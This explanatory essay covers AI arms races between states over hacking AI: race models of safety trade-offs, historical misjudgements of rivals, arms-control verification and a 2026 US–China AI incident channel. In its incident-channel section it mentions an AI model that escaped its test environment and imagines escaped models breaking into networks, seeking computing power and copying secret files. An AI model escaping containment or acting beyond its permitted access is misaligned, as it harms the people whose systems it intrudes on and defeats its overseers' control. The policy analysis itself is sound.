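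Rival states react to each other in cyberspace, and "arms race" is a fair description. There is much less evidence that they are spending on AI for hacking at the pace the academic definition requires. But the danger that most worries people who study such races is that competitors will neglect safety, and this depends on how much each side wants to be first, not on how much it spends.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

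*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this danger mathematically for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

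A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so winning is worth that much. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The team that is behind therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

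*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting its rival to overtake. It sets its safety level at *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*), where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity between the teams, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With a lead of 0.2, the risk is 80% if enmity is 1 and 60% if enmity is 0.5. If the two teams are level and there is any enmity between them, neither takes any precautions.

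Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens if the teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, and cutting corners gains a team little. For two teams, their formulas give these risks:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
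|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, every increase in knowledge makes a disaster more likely. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When the teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. In the second row, enmity is lower and skill matters less, and a disaster is less likely when the teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

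Complete ignorance is the safest case in both rows, but it is hardly possible now. The paper's example of a team that does not know its own capability is an AI developer in 2013 that knew its resources but had no idea how hard the problem was. Companies that release a better model every few months know much more about their own capability than that developer did.

### Adding luck

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states' performance, meaning capability minus safety, is *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

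*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, so the weaker one has little reason to take risks and both can be careful. They may instead find that they are close, and cut corners on safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, shared knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6 and more dangerous just above it.

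Secrecy about capabilities is therefore safer when rivals are bitter enemies, are closely matched, and need only a small advantage to win. It is more dangerous when luck matters a lot, or when a state does not know it is far behind and gambles on catching up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides evidence for that kind of gamble, though its players risked much less than governments do.

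Ordinary competition in hacking does not seem very decisive. A state with better hacking AI may get into more networks for a few months, but it gains nothing permanent, and its rivals soon have similar AI. If so, Emery-Xu's model suggests that states would be safer if they knew roughly how good each other's hacking AI was. A race to build AI that could quickly improve itself might be much more decisive, and under the model secrecy would then be safer. American and Chinese officials may disagree about which of these contests they are in.

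### Which kinds of openness make a race tighter

States can be open about some things and not others. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that sharing source code and scientific results would bring AI developers closer together, because they would then differ mainly in computing power and data. The leader might then be unable to pause. If making a new AI safe took six months of extra work, for example, a less careful developer could overtake the leader in that time. A close race would also rule out safety measures that made the AI slower or weaker.

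Bostrom is more in favour of openness about safety methods and a developer's goals, because outsiders could then help with the safety work and object to bad plans. He is less sure about openness on capabilities, which he thinks might make the race closer. But he also sees a benefit in a close race, since a small group would be less likely to keep all the power of advanced AI for itself.

Publishing a model's weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, affects the race far more than publishing its test scores. Test scores may make a rival work harder, but open weights let it catch up within hours. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models technology races, suggests that a state that is behind and only moderately hostile avoids using a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, so open weights could end that restraint sooner.

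### What the models leave out about cyber operations

In both race models, the race ends once a single prize is won, and a disaster hurts every state equally. Cyber operations have no such endpoint, and the victims of a botched cyberattack may all be in one country. Sometimes, though, the harm spreads much further. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft.

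Both models also leave out spying. In them, states either have information about each other or lack it, which Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A state may have to break into a rival's networks to find out how good the rival's hacking AI is, and the break-in can look like the start of an attack. The state may also steal the AI while it is there. The risk of theft can make the state that is ahead slow down, as it reportedly did in American codebreaking research, but neither model accounts for this.

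In the models, whoever is racing also decides how much care to take. This is only partly true of a government that gets its AI from companies, because they decide how carefully to develop it while under pressure from each other. The government has to accept the level of care they took, but it can still decide how cautiously to use the AI.

Secrecy can also make war more likely without any accident in the laboratory. Scharre told Rodriguez that a government can count a rival's ships and aircraft and decide not to fight, but it has no good way to compare algorithms without fighting. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win. A government could correct some of these mistakes by demonstrating what it can do, but it would often lose the capability it revealed.

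### Three misjudged rivals

The Americans began the Manhattan Project largely because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. The fear also affected safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and wanted more time for calculations. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some remained uneasy until the first test.

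In November 1944 an American intelligence team found German papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, resigned from it because the threat of a German bomb had been the reason for the work, but almost nobody else left.

The next overestimate began in 1957, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, falsely boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and American politicians began to talk of a "missile gap". By 1961, when the Americans learned they had been wrong, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

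Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this build-up by credibly revealing what it had. But the United States built most of its missiles after 1961, when its officials already knew the truth. Better information might have kept the programme from starting if it had come earlier, but it did not stop the programme once there were factories, contracts and supporters in Congress behind it.

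The Air Force, which would receive many of the new missiles, also gave the highest estimates of how many the Soviets had. The same conflict of interest could affect a specialised body that tracks rivals' progress from inside a government AI project, such as the one *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes. Such a body could catch mistakes early, but its staff may find it hard to report that the rival is far behind.

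Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation, but Western governments did not understand the size of the programme until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

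Because the West underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, it did not start a biological arms race of its own, but it was also poorly prepared. The United States had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and according to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later defected, the Soviet Union went on to produce the virus by the ton. The Soviets, meanwhile, overestimated the United States. Their scientists said they had put speed before safety partly because they feared the United States would catch up, although it had given up its biological weapons in 1969.

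Overestimating a rival's hacking AI need not be as harmful as the missile gap was. If it leads a government to patch its networks faster, the work also protects against criminals and is worth doing anyway. It is more dangerous for the government to respond by planting more hidden access in the rival's power grid, because the rival may find it and conclude that its own fears were justified.

### Inspections that reveal too much

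States could avoid some of these mistakes by agreeing on limits and checking that each side keeps to them. Without such checks, even rivals who would both prefer to stop may carry on. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models AI companies that would each stop if and only if their competitors did. When they cannot monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out, hoping the others will give up first.

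An arms control agreement between two states has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it exposes the inspected state to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the trade-off between transparency and security. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states will not reach an agreement, even one that would leave both better off.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq before the 2003 war. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden earlier weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. He obstructed the inspections, and American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that there would have been no war without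 this trade-off between allowing inspections and protecting himself. That may go too far, since some American leaders wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

Two other cases show how states can get around the problem. In the 1920s the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could check the numbers without inspections. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, partly because Britain did not want inspectors to discover how few supplies it had. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of medium-range missiles and allowed inspections. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

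The trade-off between verification and secrecy is especially sharp in cyberspace. To check that a cyber unit had no forbidden hacking AI, inspectors would have to examine its models, tools and networks. They would see its exploits, so their own government could patch the vulnerabilities those exploits rely on, and they might learn which targets the unit had already broken into. They would also get the kind of access to its networks that an intruder may spend months seeking. Even then, they could not be sure the unit had no forbidden model, because it could keep a copy on a disk in another building.

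It is also hard to decide what to ban, because the models that are best at hacking also write software for businesses and find flaws for defenders. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe this dilemma more generally: states may want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses. Burgers and Robinson argue in *Keep Dreaming* that governments would struggle to agree on cyber arms control and that any rules they did pass would not work. They note that many states and companies see attack as the best form of defence, and so would see a ban on offensive tools as a ban on protecting themselves.

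A neutral inspector could in theory report only whether each side had complied, which Coe and Vaynman consider a promising way to avoid the trade-off for missiles. In cyberspace, an inspector with access to both sides' hacking tools would be an extremely attractive target for everyone else's hackers. Limits on large data centres are more practical because inspectors can partly check them from outside, but they would do little about models that already exist.

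### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

A deal without inspections is possible if each side can detect violations on its own. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. American companies and security firms could look for violations in their own networks. They reported fewer such thefts for a while, though the security firm FireEye said the decline began in 2014, before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

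In September 2026, after another summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

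Each government decides what to tell the other through the incident channel, so the channel avoids the trade-off between transparency and security, but it cannot be used to prove that either government is keeping to a limit. It is best suited to accidents. If the AI model that escaped its test environment in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese military network, a quick message from Washington might have kept Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack.

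Beijing would have reason to doubt the message, since a government whose spies had been caught could also call the intrusion an accident. Beijing could check part of the story against its own records, because an escaped model that searched a network for computing power would leave different traces from one that went straight to the war plans. But a careful spy could imitate an accident, and an escaped model might copy secret files without anyone having intended it.

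The channel is hardest to use when the accident involves a secret system. If an agency's classified model escaped, warning the other side would reveal that the model existed and some of what it could do. Officials would be tempted to wait and hope the other side did not notice, and a late confession would be less believable than a prompt one.

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs and China refused. A channel between technical staff may be more reliable than one that needs a minister's approval during a diplomatic row, but neither government has said publicly who would answer a call on one.

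The dialogue might do more to reduce fear over a longer period. Patell and Guest argue that a state can reassure its rivals if it would suffer for breaking its word, for instance because it made the promise publicly. By that standard, an unwritten agreement that only one side has described offers little reassurance. They add that rivals are easier to reassure when they are unsure whether a powerful new capability is possible, because a modest promise may then be enough to prevent drastic action.

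In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader, can lead rivals to make arms control agreements, and that states that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose agreements with light monitoring. Neither Trump nor Xi was new in 2026, so this does not obviously explain the September announcement, though rapid progress in AI may have created similar uncertainty. As a modest next step, the two governments could write down what counts as an incident and how soon they must report it, without showing each other any models or exploits.
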